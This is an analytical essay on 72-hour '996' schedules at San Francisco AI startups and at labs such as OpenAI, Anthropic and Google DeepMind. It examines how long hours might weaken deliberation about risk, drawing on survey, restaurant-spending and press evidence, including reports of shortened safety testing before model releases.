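# Extreme working hours at AI startups and Chinese labs, and their effect on deliberation about risk

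## What a 72-hour week is and how it could affect judgement about risk

996 is a work schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, or 72 hours including breaks. It spread through Chinese internet companies in the 2010s, and China's highest court ruled against it in 2021. By 2025, AI startups in the United States were asking for similar hours. One of them, Rilla, told applicants not to bother unless they were excited about "working ~70 hrs/week in person" (Fortune, 2025). Press accounts describe some researchers at the largest AI developers, known in the field as labs, working as long or longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that these companies have warned for years that their technology could become extraordinarily dangerous, while their business has grown enormously. So it matters whether a 72-hour week makes the people who build AI think less,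 or less well, about its risks, but there is little direct evidence on this.

A typical long week in China is shorter than the 72 hours of 996. *Overwork Without Premium* (Ouyang, 2026) pooled eleven rounds of a national survey from 2006 to 2023, covering 36,282 workers outside farming, and found a median week of 48 to 50 hours in every round. In 2006, 73.7 percent of manual workers worked 48 hours or more, compared with 38.1 percent of managers and professionals, and the share was still higher among blue-collar workers in 2023. Some programmers do work until 9 p.m., but they are unusual. Findings about overworked factory staff may not apply to someone who chose the schedule and holds shares in the company.

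A week has 168 hours, of which eight hours of sleep a night take 56. Of the remaining 112, a 40-hour job leaves 72, a 72-hour job leaves 40 and a 90-hour job leaves 22. Someone on a 996 schedule has four of those 40 hours on each working day for the commute, meals away from the desk, housework, family and everything else, and the other 16 on the day off. Anyone who wants more time has to sleep less, and each hour cut from the night frees seven hours a week. Some people on this schedule will therefore be rested but out of touch with life outside work, and others will keep up with friends and reading but go to work tired.

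Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues (2021), in *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke*, estimated for the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization that working 55 hours or more a week accounted for 745,194 deaths from those two causes in 2016. This section is about judgement rather than health, and a schedule could damage the heart without affecting judgement, or the reverse.

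The judgement at issue is deliberation, the time and attention people give to whether, when and how to build or release something, as distinct from building it. Suppose an engineer runs pre-deployment testing, the checks for dangerous abilities or behaviour that a company makes before it releases an AI model. Three days before the launch she gets a result she can't explain and asks for another week of tests. To do this she has to notice that the result is odd, care about it, and be willing to annoy her colleagues. Or suppose a researcher reads a critic's argument that his project should not go ahead, and thinks about it long enough to work out where he disagrees. Project plans don't set aside time for this, so he may well do it in the 40 or so waking hours a week he has outside work, or not at all.

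### Four routes from hours to judgement

Long hours could affect deliberation through fatigue, time pressure, selection or isolation. But competition between companies could produce the same behaviour even if the hours had no effect. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the competitive argument bluntly in September 2026, in remarks quoted by Axios: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps train the Olmo language models, attributes the hours themselves to competition in Interconnects' *Burning out*, writing that people work this hard because the standard for staying relevant keeps rising.

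If Lambert is right, competition between companies both lengthens the working week and reduces testing. Companies with long hours would then also test less, and an observer could easily blame the hours. Competition may also do some of its harm by exhausting people through long hours. A shorter week would help if exhaustion is part of the problem, but not if competition alone reduces testing. Useful evidence would therefore come from cases where hours differ but competitive pressure is about the same.

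Fatigue is reduced alertness and performance from too little sleep or too many hours awake or at work. A tired engineer might miss an odd test result, or notice it but lack the energy to argue. Lambert reports in Interconnects that overwork pushes people into narrower and less creative approaches, and that as he burns out he gets worse at spotting technical dead ends. This is one person's account, though he is well placed to describe his own mind. *When Human Fatigue Becomes AI's Weakest Link* (2025), a post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that tired developers make more mistakes in design and code, and that these could replicate in later systems as AI begins to help build its successors. The post offers no measurements from AI companies.

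If fatigue impairs judgement about risk, the same person should judge worse at the end of an 80-hour week than after several days off, whether or not a launch is near. If staff cut tests because of competition instead, rest should make little difference. They would cut tests when a rival was about to release and run them when none was, however tired they were.

Time pressure means having less time than a task seems to need, whether or not the person is tired. Lambert writes that the to-do list is never empty, since there is always one more experiment to run or colleague's code to review. Tasks with no due date, such as reading a critic's work, tend to get put off. People under time pressure would probably drop optional checks first and resume them once someone extends the deadline, even if they sleep no more than before.

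If the deadline and staff are fixed, however, a longer week relieves time pressure. Cutting a team's week from 72 hours to 40 could leave even less time for a second look. Long hours add to the pressure only if managers plan more work to fill them, which seems plausible but needs evidence. The effect of competition is also hard to separate from that of time pressure, because a rival's release may have set the deadline. One way to tell them apart would be to give a team two spare weeks. A team that had simply lacked time should spend some of them on tests, whereas a company that is racing will probably launch two weeks early.

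Selection is the way a schedule changes who applies, whom the company hires and who stays. According to KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*, a radio discussion, some employers use 996 as a recruitment filter. The logic, which Ouyang sets out, is that employers competing for scarce professionals can treat long hours as a sign of qualities they have no way to observe directly. But a filter for commitment probably removes other people too. Someone with doubts about a product has less reason to give it 72 hours a week than someone without them. (This is an inference; the sources on hiring don't measure doubt.)

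If long hours screen out doubters, there should be few doubters among new hires on their first day, before the schedule has tired them. Cutting the week to 45 hours would not bring doubters back, at least until the company had hired many new people. Alternatively, the race and the money may attract the same people whatever the hours. Lambert mentions colleagues in the field who keep going because they are on a path to generational wealth, and shares worth that much would presumably also attract them to a company with normal hours. A fair test would compare companies with similar products and pay but different working hours.

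Isolation is the loss of contact with people and ideas outside work because work takes nearly all waking time. Lambert says that cramming and keeping technical context pushes out hobbies and peace of mind. Carolyn Chen, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who has written a book on work as religion in Silicon Valley, told KQED that people in tech see themselves as being on a mission to change the world, and compared their commitment to religious devotion. People this committed may not miss outside contact. If isolation affects their judgement, people on long weeks would be worse at stating the main objections to their work than equally curious colleagues on short ones. If competition is the better explanation, they would know the objections and build anyway.

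The little evidence on this last point leans towards competition, or at least away from simple ignorance. Jasmine Sun, a writer, has held long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading labs. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary, they acknowledge the risks and keep building. When Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all had no idea, and they admitted that it was a scary time and that mass job losses were coming. Isolation could still play a part. Researchers can learn of an objection in a minute but may need a weekend to work through it, and it would be hard to tell from an interview like Sun's which they had done. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead blames institutional pressure within the labs to push the technology forward, which it says can distort everything employees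 think, do and say. Such pressure would also exist in a 40-hour week.

### Why hours are hard to measure

Assessing any of the four routes requires a reliable figure for hours, and few exist. Apart from indirect signs such as weekend spending on company cards, most of the numbers come from workers or their employers, and both have reasons to exaggerate. Lora Kelley, a journalist who covered 996 for the New York Times, told KQED that a lot of the talk is signalling. After several years of layoffs, workers want to show that they deserve their pay, and founders want investors and recruits to take them seriously. Lambert also calls plenty of it "performative flexing" on social media, but insists that enough of it is real.

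Researchers have studied this kind of exaggeration in the general workforce by comparing people's estimates of their weekly working hours with time diaries, in which they account for all 24 hours of a day, activity by activity. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) made this comparison using American surveys from 2003 to 2007 and Belgian surveys in which 1,796 workers kept a diary for seven days running. It puts the average overstatement at 5 to 10 percent. In both countries, people who claimed longer hours overstated them more, and most of the overstatement came from those who claimed 60 hours or more. One reason the paper suggests is that a low answer might look lazy. Americans also underestimate their free time, reporting less than 20 hours a week when their diaries show at least 35.

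Part of this result did not hold up when Frazis and Stewart (2014) rechecked the American data in *Is the workweek really overestimated?* One column of the main table gives an average of 43.5 hours for all workers, which is impossible because the averages for women (43.9) and men (46.7) are both higher. When Frazis and Stewart redid the calculation, the error depended on how people were asked. People asked about their usual week in the time-use survey overstated their hours by 3.7. People whom an interviewer took step by step through the previous week understated theirs by almost an hour, when compared with diaries covering the same weeks of the month.

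The growing gap among people who claim long weeks did hold up, but it means less than it seems to. Frazis and Stewart write reported hours *h* as true hours *h*\* plus an error *e*. It follows that

Cov(*h*, *e*) = Cov(*h*\*, *e*) + Var(*e*).

Because people misreport their hours by different amounts, those who report longer weeks will tend to overstate them more, unless people with truly long weeks understate theirs enough to cancel the effect. If three engineers all work 60 hours but report 50, 60 and 70, the one with the highest figure has overstated the most. A claim of 90 hours therefore deserves more suspicion than a claim of 45, but people who really work 90 hours may be no more prone to exaggerate than anyone else.

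How much people overstate their hours also seems to depend on their occupation. Robinson and Gershuny's *Occupational Differences in Estimates of Time at Work* (2012) found that lawyers claimed about seven hours a week more than their diaries showed, and doctors only 1.3 hours more. Fewer than 2 percent of lawyers reported working more than 80 hours a week, despite the profession's reputation. The exact figures need some caution because this is a draft working paper that draws on the same American surveys. It also provides no evidence on whether AI researchers report their hours more like lawyers or doctors.

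Even an accurate count of hours at the office wouldn't measure how hard people work there. Software engineers on 996 schedules told the South China Morning Post that they could not fully concentrate for 12 hours. One of them, at a cloud company in Beijing, did his best coding between 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. and spent much of the day before then talking with colleagues. This hardly matters for isolation, since time spent chatting at the office is still time away from everyone else. But it might matter a good deal for fatigue, because a slack 72-hour week could be less tiring than an intense 55-hour one.

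Some researchers avoid self-reports, which people can exaggerate, by using commits, the timestamped changes that programmers save to a shared body of code. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Working Time of Developers in IT Companies*, compared commits from Chinese and American companies on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that long hours were more common at the Chinese ones. But *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) found that about a third of developers don't keep ordinary office hours and do much of their work in the evenings and at weekends. A Saturday commit may therefore come from someone working a longer week or from someone working the same hours at different times. Commits also record only changes to code, so an engineer who spends Saturday rechecking a worrying test result may leave no trace in the log.

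## San Francisco AI startups that hire for a 72-hour week

Job advertisements are an imperfect source on working hours because they show the hours a company wants applicants to expect rather than the hours its staff work. They do show when startups began openly asking for long weeks. Inaki Berenguer, who founded an insurance startup in 2016 and now runs a fund that invests in AI companies, told Quartz that long hours used to be for founders and a small circle of early or senior employees. He said that at many AI startups, everyone now comes in on Sundays for meetings.

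At the end of 2024, openly demanding such hours could still draw a backlash. *This 22-year-old CEO still demands 80-hour workweeks after backlash* (Mikhail, 2024) described how Daksh Gupta defended the long week at his startup, Greptile. By the following summer, other companies were stating the hours in their advertisements, and in July 2025 Wired reported that startups around San Francisco were adopting versions of 996.

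Rilla, which the BBC describes as something of a poster child for the schedule, is in New York, not San Francisco. It sells employers AI systems for monitoring sales staff on client visits. Its head of growth, Will Gao, told Wired that nearly all of its 80 employees worked 996 (Nolan, 2025, *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed '996' work model*). One of Rilla's engineering jobs pays $200,000 to $300,000 a year, according to Entrepreneur's *What Is 996?* Rilla had 120 employees by the time the BBC wrote about it, so the warning in its advertisements evidently hadn't stopped it from hiring.

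Other companies word the demand differently. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) reports that Sonatic, an AI startup in San Francisco, advertised an on-site job "7 days a week" with free housing and a subscription to a dating service. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, specifies Monday to Saturday in the office. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, quotes the founder of Icon, which makes advertisements, as saying the company hires only top engineers "with no life". Lovable, a company in Stockholm, asks for "Long hours, high pace" and for people who thrive on urgency "with AGI timelines approaching". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

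Lovable's advertisement is the most relevant to deliberation about risk, because it gives the approach of AGI as a reason to hurry. People who see AGI's approach as a reason to slow down will probably apply elsewhere.

It is much less clear how common such advertisements are. Reports repeatedly cite Rilla and Sonatic, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Is the Race for First-Mover Advantage Normalising 996 in Tech?* puts the number of AI startups worldwide at more than 70,000. The Week's *The 996 economy*, summarising the Washington Post, says that a typical listing in Silicon Valley offers an amazing salary, a "hacker house" in San Francisco, "crazy equity" and 996. That wording almost exactly matches a single post by Gregor Zunic, which a developer quotes in a blog post called *996*, so the description of a typical listing may be based on that post alone.

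The evidence that companies write 996 into contracts is even weaker. In Garfinkle's *Originated in China, the "996" schedule* (2025), the investor Jen Holmstrom says she has heard from companies doing executive searches that some AI companies want such clauses, "not universally but in specific instances". A year later, Fortune (2026) was still reporting that companies were looking into such clauses.

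### Cognition's offer to Windsurf staff

Most people who work 996 at a startup knew about the schedule when they applied, but the staff of Windsurf, which makes an AI code editor, did not. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, a co-founder and some of its researchers. Cognition, a rival that sells an AI software engineer called Devin, then bought the rest of the company. On 14 July, Wu (2025) promised in *Cognition's acquisition of Windsurf* that the Windsurf team would "continue to operate as they have been" for the immediate future.

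Three weeks later, Cognition had cut 30 people and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so, The Information reported in *Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff*. Staff had until 10 August to leave with nine months' salary or to stay and work at least six days or 80 hours a week (Shibu, 2025, *'We Don't Believe in Work-Life Balance'*). A typical buyout is four weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, so someone with two years' service could expect about six weeks' pay elsewhere, compared with about 39 weeks from Cognition. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, publicly defended the terms, writing that the company was upfront about its "extreme performance culture" when hiring and acknowledging that Windsurf's people had not expected to join Cognition.

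The offer was close to an experiment on whether long hours screen out doubters, because Windsurf had hired these people for a different job and Cognition then imposed the hours on all of them at once. If long hours do have that effect, the people who left should have had more reservations about the product than those who stayed. Shibu's article appeared four days before the deadline, too early to report how many had left or what they thought. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, since staff were also choosing whether to work for a new owner after a chaotic month. According to Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*, the purchase had also given all of them accelerated vesting, so they owned their shares sooner than planned. They therefore had less money to lose by leaving, whether or not they had doubts.

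### Saturday meals on company cards

The best evidence that anyone's behaviour changed comes from restaurant receipts. Ramp issues corporate cards, so it can tell when its customers' employees buy food. In Ramp's *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025), its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, took card transactions for restaurants, delivery and takeout at businesses based in San Francisco. He worked out what share of them fell in each hour of the week, then compared January to August 2025 with the same months of 2024. For each hour *h*, the change is

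*d*(*h*) = *n*₂₀₂₅(*h*) / *N*₂₀₂₅ − *n*₂₀₂₄(*h*) / *N*₂₀₂₄,

where *n*(*h*) is the number of transactions in that hour and *N* is the total for all 168 hours. Dividing by the total prevents growth in Ramp's own business from looking like growth in weekend work.

The share rose from about noon on Saturday until midnight and changed little at other times. Kharazian found no similar rise in 2024 or earlier years. In New York the Saturday rise was roughly a quarter as large and came mostly after 8 p.m., which he thought looked more like late dinners than an extra working day. The San Francisco rise also appeared in industries other than software, though he notes that Ramp's customers in any industry tend to be keen on technology.

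Kharazian gave no figure in his post for the size of the San Francisco rise. He later told KQED that perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 more people in the city were working weekends, but did not explain how he reached that estimate. Ramp has about 1.5 percent of the American market for corporate and small-business cards, according to Fortune, so a figure for the whole city would require extrapolating heavily from unusual customers. He also told KQED that spending had jumped on both Saturdays and Sundays, whereas in his post he had reported a jump only on Saturdays. A rise confined to Saturday fits a six-day week better than the seven-day weeks that some founders boast about.

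Restaurant spending is only a proxy for work, and Saturday's share of it can rise without anyone working more Saturdays. Suppose a company's staff put 90 weekday meals, five Saturday meals and five Sunday meals on their cards. If the company opens a canteen and weekday card meals fall to 40, Saturday's share doubles from 5 to 10 percent. Sunday's share would also double, so Kharazian's post, which describes a rise on Saturdays only, counts against this explanation, though his remark to KQED about Sundays would fit it.

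Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Companies may have begun to pay for Saturday lunches that staff used to buy themselves. People who had always worked Saturdays at home may have gone back to the office, and Kharazian connects the rise to companies calling employees back. Or Ramp may have signed up more startups that already worked Saturdays, which would raise the average without any company changing its schedule. Even if more people are working Saturdays, a lunch order doesn't show that someone stayed until 9 p.m., or how long they worked from Monday to Friday. Quartz goes too far in using these data to support the view of Martin Mignot, a partner at the investment firm Index Ventures, that 996 has "quietly become the norm across tech".

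Quartz points out that the AI boom began in 2023, but the Saturday spending appeared only in 2025. It offers the weak job market as one possible explanation. Unemployment among recent graduates had reached 4.8 percent, above the overall average, and postings for junior jobs had fallen by 7 percent in a year. If that is right, companies lengthened the week partly because applicants had less power to refuse, and not only because of competition. New York's startups compete with many of the same rivals but seem to have added far fewer Saturdays. Comparing how startups in the two cities test their products could help separate the effects of long hours from those of competition, but the card data don't cover testing.

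### The case for the long week

The founders and investors who defend these hours mostly argue that time is short. Berenguer told the Washington Post that whoever builds first in AI will capture the market and that the window is two to three years, as quoted in Slashdot's *Some Startups Are Demanding 12-Hour Days, Six Days a Week from Workers*. Harry Stebbings, who runs the investment fund 20VC, set off an argument among European investors in June 2025 by writing that "7 days a week is the required velocity to win right now", as Fortune (2025) reported. In Sifted's *Is '996' the only way to scale* (2025), Mignot says the opportunity is so large and the field is moving so fast that any minute away from the product is a loss.

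Orosz gives the startup Magic as an example of how fast a lead can shrink. In 2024, Magic claimed that its model could take in 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) at once, about a thousand times what most models could handle. A year later, Magic had no public product, and its lead had fallen to between 50 and 100 times because Google's models could take in two million tokens and Anthropic's one million. Magic might have kept more of its advantage by releasing a product sooner, which is the founders' point, but Orosz doesn't say that short hours caused the delay.

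Long weeks also let a startup stay small. Six people working 72 hours supply 432 hours a week, nearly as many as eleven people working 40. Six people form 15 pairs who may need to keep each other informed, and eleven form 55. If coordination takes up much of the week, the smaller team will get more done in about the same hours, at least until its members tire. The argument is strongest for a young company with few people and no settled product. Mignot himself thinks the intensity belongs to an early "Big Bang phase", after which a company needs processes that make the pace sustainable.

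Another question is whether employees consent to these hours. Wu says that Cognition tells applicants what to expect. Gao told the BBC that Rilla looks for people like Olympic athletes, with "obsession, infinite ambition". He said its hours are long but not rigid, and that if he has a good idea he may work until 2 or 3 a.m. and then come in around noon. Shares in the company are supposed to make the arrangement fair. Orosz expects his readers to refuse to work more than 80 hours a week indefinitely for less than they would earn in a 40-hour job, but he expects most would do it for one to three years if they left with $10 million.

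Orosz thinks some of the 40 or so Windsurf employees who went to Google may have made more than $10 million, but Maginative reports that employees who had joined the startup in the previous year received nothing from the Google deal. An investor can put money into dozens of startups and do well if one of them succeeds, but an employee has only one job. So Stebbings and Mignot could be right that the schedule makes money for their funds and still be giving bad advice to the people who work it.

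Consent also depends on having other options. Tamara Myles, an academic and author quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, says an employee may stay because jobs are scarce or because their visa depends on the job. An employee in that position can't easily risk annoying a founder by asking for another week of tests, even if they have doubts about the product.

### Who stays away

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told the BBC that young founders mistakenly treat long hours as necessary and sufficient for productivity. He thinks that 996 cuts people off from their families, puts off older workers who get more done in less time, and leads to burnout in the long run. He objects to imposing the schedule on employees, but he would be shocked to find a founder working less than 70 to 80 hours a week and would probably not invest.

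Mignot concedes part of this, writing that 996 may be "particularly appealing" to younger people who have no families yet. Atli Thorkelsson, who helps companies backed by the investment firm Redpoint recruit, told Garfinkle that top performers mostly work six days a week anyway but don't necessarily want to hear in an interview that they must. He doubts that a company can keep the rule once it has a couple of hundred employees and needs experienced leaders. If he is right, advertising the hours drives away some people who would have been willing to work them.

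Magnus Müller, a founder of the AI startup Browser Use, responded to the general criticism by saying that Silicon Valley is "more like kindergarten" compared with the German village where he grew up, where farmers work more than 12 hours a day, seven days a week. His comparison shows that people can bear the hours, but it doesn't address Das's complaint, which is about people who turn the job down. Gao's flexible hours are a better answer, although being free to work until 3 a.m. may not help a parent much. Seth Bannon, an investor who builds science-based startups, accepts that some people will drop out. He told Sifted that founders who can't sustain the effort will probably lose to those who can, and that exercise, food and sleep improve endurance.

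A startup that loses people with experience and savings may be left with staff who share their worries about AI but are less able to act on them. Someone who has lived through a bad launch is probably more likely to recognise the signs of another, and someone with savings can more easily risk an argument with the boss. The evidence above doesn't show that 996 screens out people who worry about AI, and a 23-year-old may well be more anxious about it than a 45-year-old.

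Opposition to 996 has come mostly from companies that never adopted it. Linear, a project-management software company valued at $1.25 billion, has 100 employees across ten time zones. Its chief executive, Karri Saarinen, says in Entrepreneur's *Why the CEO of a $1 Billion Startup Rejects Silicon Valley's Hustle Culture* that the output of more demanding companies is "actually not that good". Brainbase Labs, an AI startup, argues in a public statement that a factory's output of rivets rises in proportion to hours worked, but engineers' progress on a better electric motor does not.

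Startups that tried the schedule and publicly dropped it in 2026 are hard to find. That may not mean 996 works for those who chose it, since a company that quietly stops asking for Saturdays has no reason to announce it, and one that has gone out of business can't. Companies that kept the schedule have also had mixed success. Cognition's valuation reached $4 billion in 2025, but its tool Devin was among the AI tools that respondents mentioned least in Orosz's survey of software engineers that year. Icon, despite its seven-day weeks, seemed to be turning into an ordinary advertising agency.

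### What an application company has to decide

Most of the startups named here build applications, often on top of models that larger companies have trained. Those larger companies decide whether to train a model that might help someone build a weapon or break into a power station, and the startups rely on them to have tested for such abilities. There are exceptions such as Magic, which trains its own model, but most of the startups make smaller and more frequent decisions about risk.

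There is little public evidence about how these startups make decisions about risk, so we have to infer the decisions they face from their products. Devin can act on its own through GitHub and the workplace messaging service Slack, so Cognition must decide what Devin may change without a person's approval and what happens if someone hides a malicious instruction in a file it reads. Rilla has to consider whether a client knows that an AI system is analysing the conversation, and whether a manager should be able to discipline a salesperson based on the system's output. Whenever a developer releases a better model, companies that build on its models must choose between switching customers over at once and testing for a week while rivals switch.

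A mistake at one of these startups would usually do less harm than one at a company that trains the most powerful models, and the startup can often reverse it. But a team of six is unlikely to have separate testers. The engineer who wrote a feature at midnight may also decide whether it is safe to ship, so fatigue could affect both the building and the checking.

Suranga Chandratillake, a former founder and now a partner at Balderton Capital, comes closest to describing an effect on deliberation. He told Fortune in 2025 that founders who are always working get addicted to small daily improvements and "completely miss some big strategic shift". The better ones, he wrote during the same debate, step back, reflect and talk to other people. This is one investor's impression, and he has some stake in it because his firm runs a wellbeing programme for founders. He is also talking about commercial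 changes, which founders have a financial reason to notice. If long hours make them miss even those, they will probably miss risks to customers or strangers too. Chandratillake accepts short bursts of intense work. He frequently worked through the night before funding rounds and quarterly deadlines at his own startup, Blinkx, and he tells founders to rest because another crunch is usually a couple of weeks away.

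## Long sprints and safety decisions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Such startups rely on larger companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where some staff report work weeks as long as any the startups advertise.

The highest figure comes from a Wall Street Journal article, *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025), which reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week. It isn't clear how many people the reporters asked, though they wrote that "several" top researchers compared their circumstances to war. The figure presumably rests on these people's own accounts of their hours, and people who claim very long weeks tend to overstate them most.

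A 100-hour week with eight hours of sleep a night would leave less than two hours a day for everything else, so people who claim to work 100 hours are either sleeping less or counting things that others wouldn't call work. One of the Journal's examples is Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher who no longer has time for social media and instead follows his colleagues' theories and experiments on the company's Slack channels. Some people would count an evening spent this way as leisure rather than work.

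Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Journal that "everyone is working all the time", according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. That can't be literally true, and a passage from the article, reposted in JL's *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks* (2025), describes only the subset of workers who improve the core models or build new abilities into products. Axios also described such overwork as limited to a small set of very well-paid experts. But this group's hours probably matter more for deliberation than the company average, because its members know the newest models best.

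In August 2026 the BBC published accounts from current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic, though it is unclear how many, described sprints, periods of unusually long hours before a release or deadline, that lasted weeks and took more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). One former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025, reported working at least 70 hours in most weeks there and now works 50 to 60 hours a week at an AI startup, except during sprints. Moving from a lab to a startup therefore doesn't always mean a longer week. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC.

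Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* reports that, according to the same person, sprints took place before the startup released new products and features. If the labs' sprints follow the same pattern, staff will be most tired at about the time they do pre-deployment testing. It would also be hard to separate the effects of fatigue from those of an approaching launch.

AI tools don't seem to have shortened the working week. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley followed hundreds of employees at a technology company for eight months. Those who used AI worked faster, but they took on more tasks and worked longer days, Asia Business Daily reported. This lends some support to the idea that employers fill any time their staff save, though some of the extra work was reviewing what the AI had produced.

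### Brin's memo and OpenAI's week off

In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, that 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity" (Ma, 2025, *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week*). He justified the long week by saying that "the final race to AGI is afoot", and complained that a few people did the bare minimum and demoralised everyone else. His advice was based on his own experience and didn't measure how long anyone at Google worked.

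Brin also thought people could work too much. Those who put in a lot more than 60 hours a week "can burn out or lose creativity", he wrote in a passage quoted in AIwire's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks in AGI Race* (2025). If he is right, the researchers in the Journal's article are well past the point where extra hours help. But he was writing about productivity, and the week that produces the most code may still be too long for someone who has to judge whether the result is safe.

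In July 2025 OpenAI gave its staff a week off. Insiders had told Wired, in reporting summarised by Futurism, that staff often worked up to 80 hours a week. Executives kept working through the break, according to Firstpost. Meta had just hired at least eight of OpenAI's researchers, and the company wanted to keep the others. So competition for staff can lead a company to give them time off, even if they are exhausted from competing over products.

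One of OpenAI's research leaders warned colleagues that Meta would use the break to pressure them into making decisions about job offers "fast and in isolation". OpenAI's managers evidently understood that people choose badly when they are rushed and have nobody to talk to. The same worry applies to decisions about releasing a model.

A researcher could have used the week off to separate the effects of fatigue from those of competition, by counting the concerns OpenAI's testers raised about similar models before and after it. The researcher would need several such breaks to be confident in the result, because one model with unusual problems could distort the count.

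### Seven weeks to build Codex

The most detailed first-hand account of a sprint is Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). He helped build Codex, an AI agent that writes and edits software, and left OpenAI soon after Codex launched. About 17 people, including eight engineers and four researchers, took it from the first line of code to public release in seven weeks. French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to join them. He got up with his newborn at 5:30 a.m., reached the office at 7, was up until 11 or midnight most nights and worked most weekends.

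On that schedule, French-Owen slept six and a half hours at most on many nights, and often less, partly because of the baby. The night before the launch, five of the team stayed up until 4 a.m. to deploy the code, then returned to the office for an announcement at 8. A warning at 3 a.m. would have reached five very tired people five hours before the announcement. French-Owen doesn't report one, and he remembers the sprint as one of the highlights of his career.

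The team had to make decisions about risk. It gave Codex access to the internet and designed it to work alone before returning its results. French-Owen writes that even the models' true capabilities weren't clear. His account of the sprint doesn't cover safety testing, which other teams may have done.

French-Owen does discuss safety at OpenAI in general, and thinks it gets more attention than the company's critics suppose. He says many people work on it, mostly on practical risks such as self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Fewer work on theoretical risks, such as AI systems that seek power. He also says OpenAI doesn't publish most of this work and should publish more. He calls his view of the company a "little window", and someone on a product team would probably see more of the practical work than the theoretical.

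Teams also kept very different hours, with some sprinting all the time, some watching over long training runs and others working at a steadier pace. The figures from the Journal, the BBC and French-Owen don't separate the people who build models from the people who test them, so they could fit a company with exhausted engineers and well-rested testers, or the reverse.

### Whether people choose these hours

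Many people in the Journal's article said they worked long hours by choice, although the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. Nathan Lambert said much the same on the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2026 (*Transcript for State of AI in 2026*). He said that the leading labs "definitely" work 996 and that people are burning out, but that at OpenAI and Anthropic "they want to do this work". Lambert trains models elsewhere and was relying partly on friends at these labs. He said these friends seem less happy on average than his friends who are professors.

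Overwork can harm people even when they choose it. Sebastian Raschka, another AI researcher on the programme, said he had overworked until he had back and neck trouble, though nobody had forced him to. Lambert, who rowed competitively at university, argues in Interconnects that researchers should learn from athletes to value rest, because mental sharpness can fade sooner than physical performance. The work has also become harder to keep track of. Lambert writes that the later part of training a leading model had two or three separate stages when ChatGPT came out, whereas teams now merge many intermediate versions.

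Senior people overwork too. In April 2026 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of AGI deployment, took medical leave for a relapse of a chronic condition. She told staff that she had postponed medical tests and new therapies to avoid missing a day of work, and had "pushed a little too far", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Her case shows that a senior executive with plenty of control over her schedule can still put off something important, though it isn't evidence of how OpenAI tests its models.

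Money and job security complicate the choice. Lambert put average pay at OpenAI at more than $1 million a year in stock. The former OpenAI employee quoted by the BBC described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. A former Meta employee said people moved onto AI teams there had to accept the move or quit. Under these conditions, even a fully rested engineer might not mention an odd test result.

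Fridman, the host, described Silicon Valley as a bubble whose members convince one another that breakthroughs are imminent, and said that people who go too far into it while working 996 might miss "some fundamental aspects of the human experience". Lambert gave the example of the "permanent underclass", the idea going around San Francisco that the second half of 2025 was the last chance to build anything of lasting value in AI. Anyone who believes this will see a month's delay as a disaster.

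However, both men were mostly describing a place rather than a work schedule. An engineer would hear the same talk in a 40-hour job in San Francisco but might not in a 90-hour job in Leeds. Long hours could still make the bubble harder to leave, because Fridman's advice was to get out of it, read history and travel, and someone working 90 hours a week has little time for that.

### Shorter tests before release

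Press reports of hurried testing at OpenAI go back to GPT-4o, which the company launched in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week. Members of the safety team said they had felt pressure to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that tests for catastrophic risks also denied skimping, but said staff had afterwards agreed not to do it that way again.

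In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for checks that had once taken months. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

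Automation is a reasonable but partial defence of shorter tests, which need not be worse if a computer can do in an afternoon what used to take a tester a month. But automated tests mostly look for problems that someone has already thought of. Testers found some of GPT-4's abilities only after two months, perhaps because nobody had thought to look for them.

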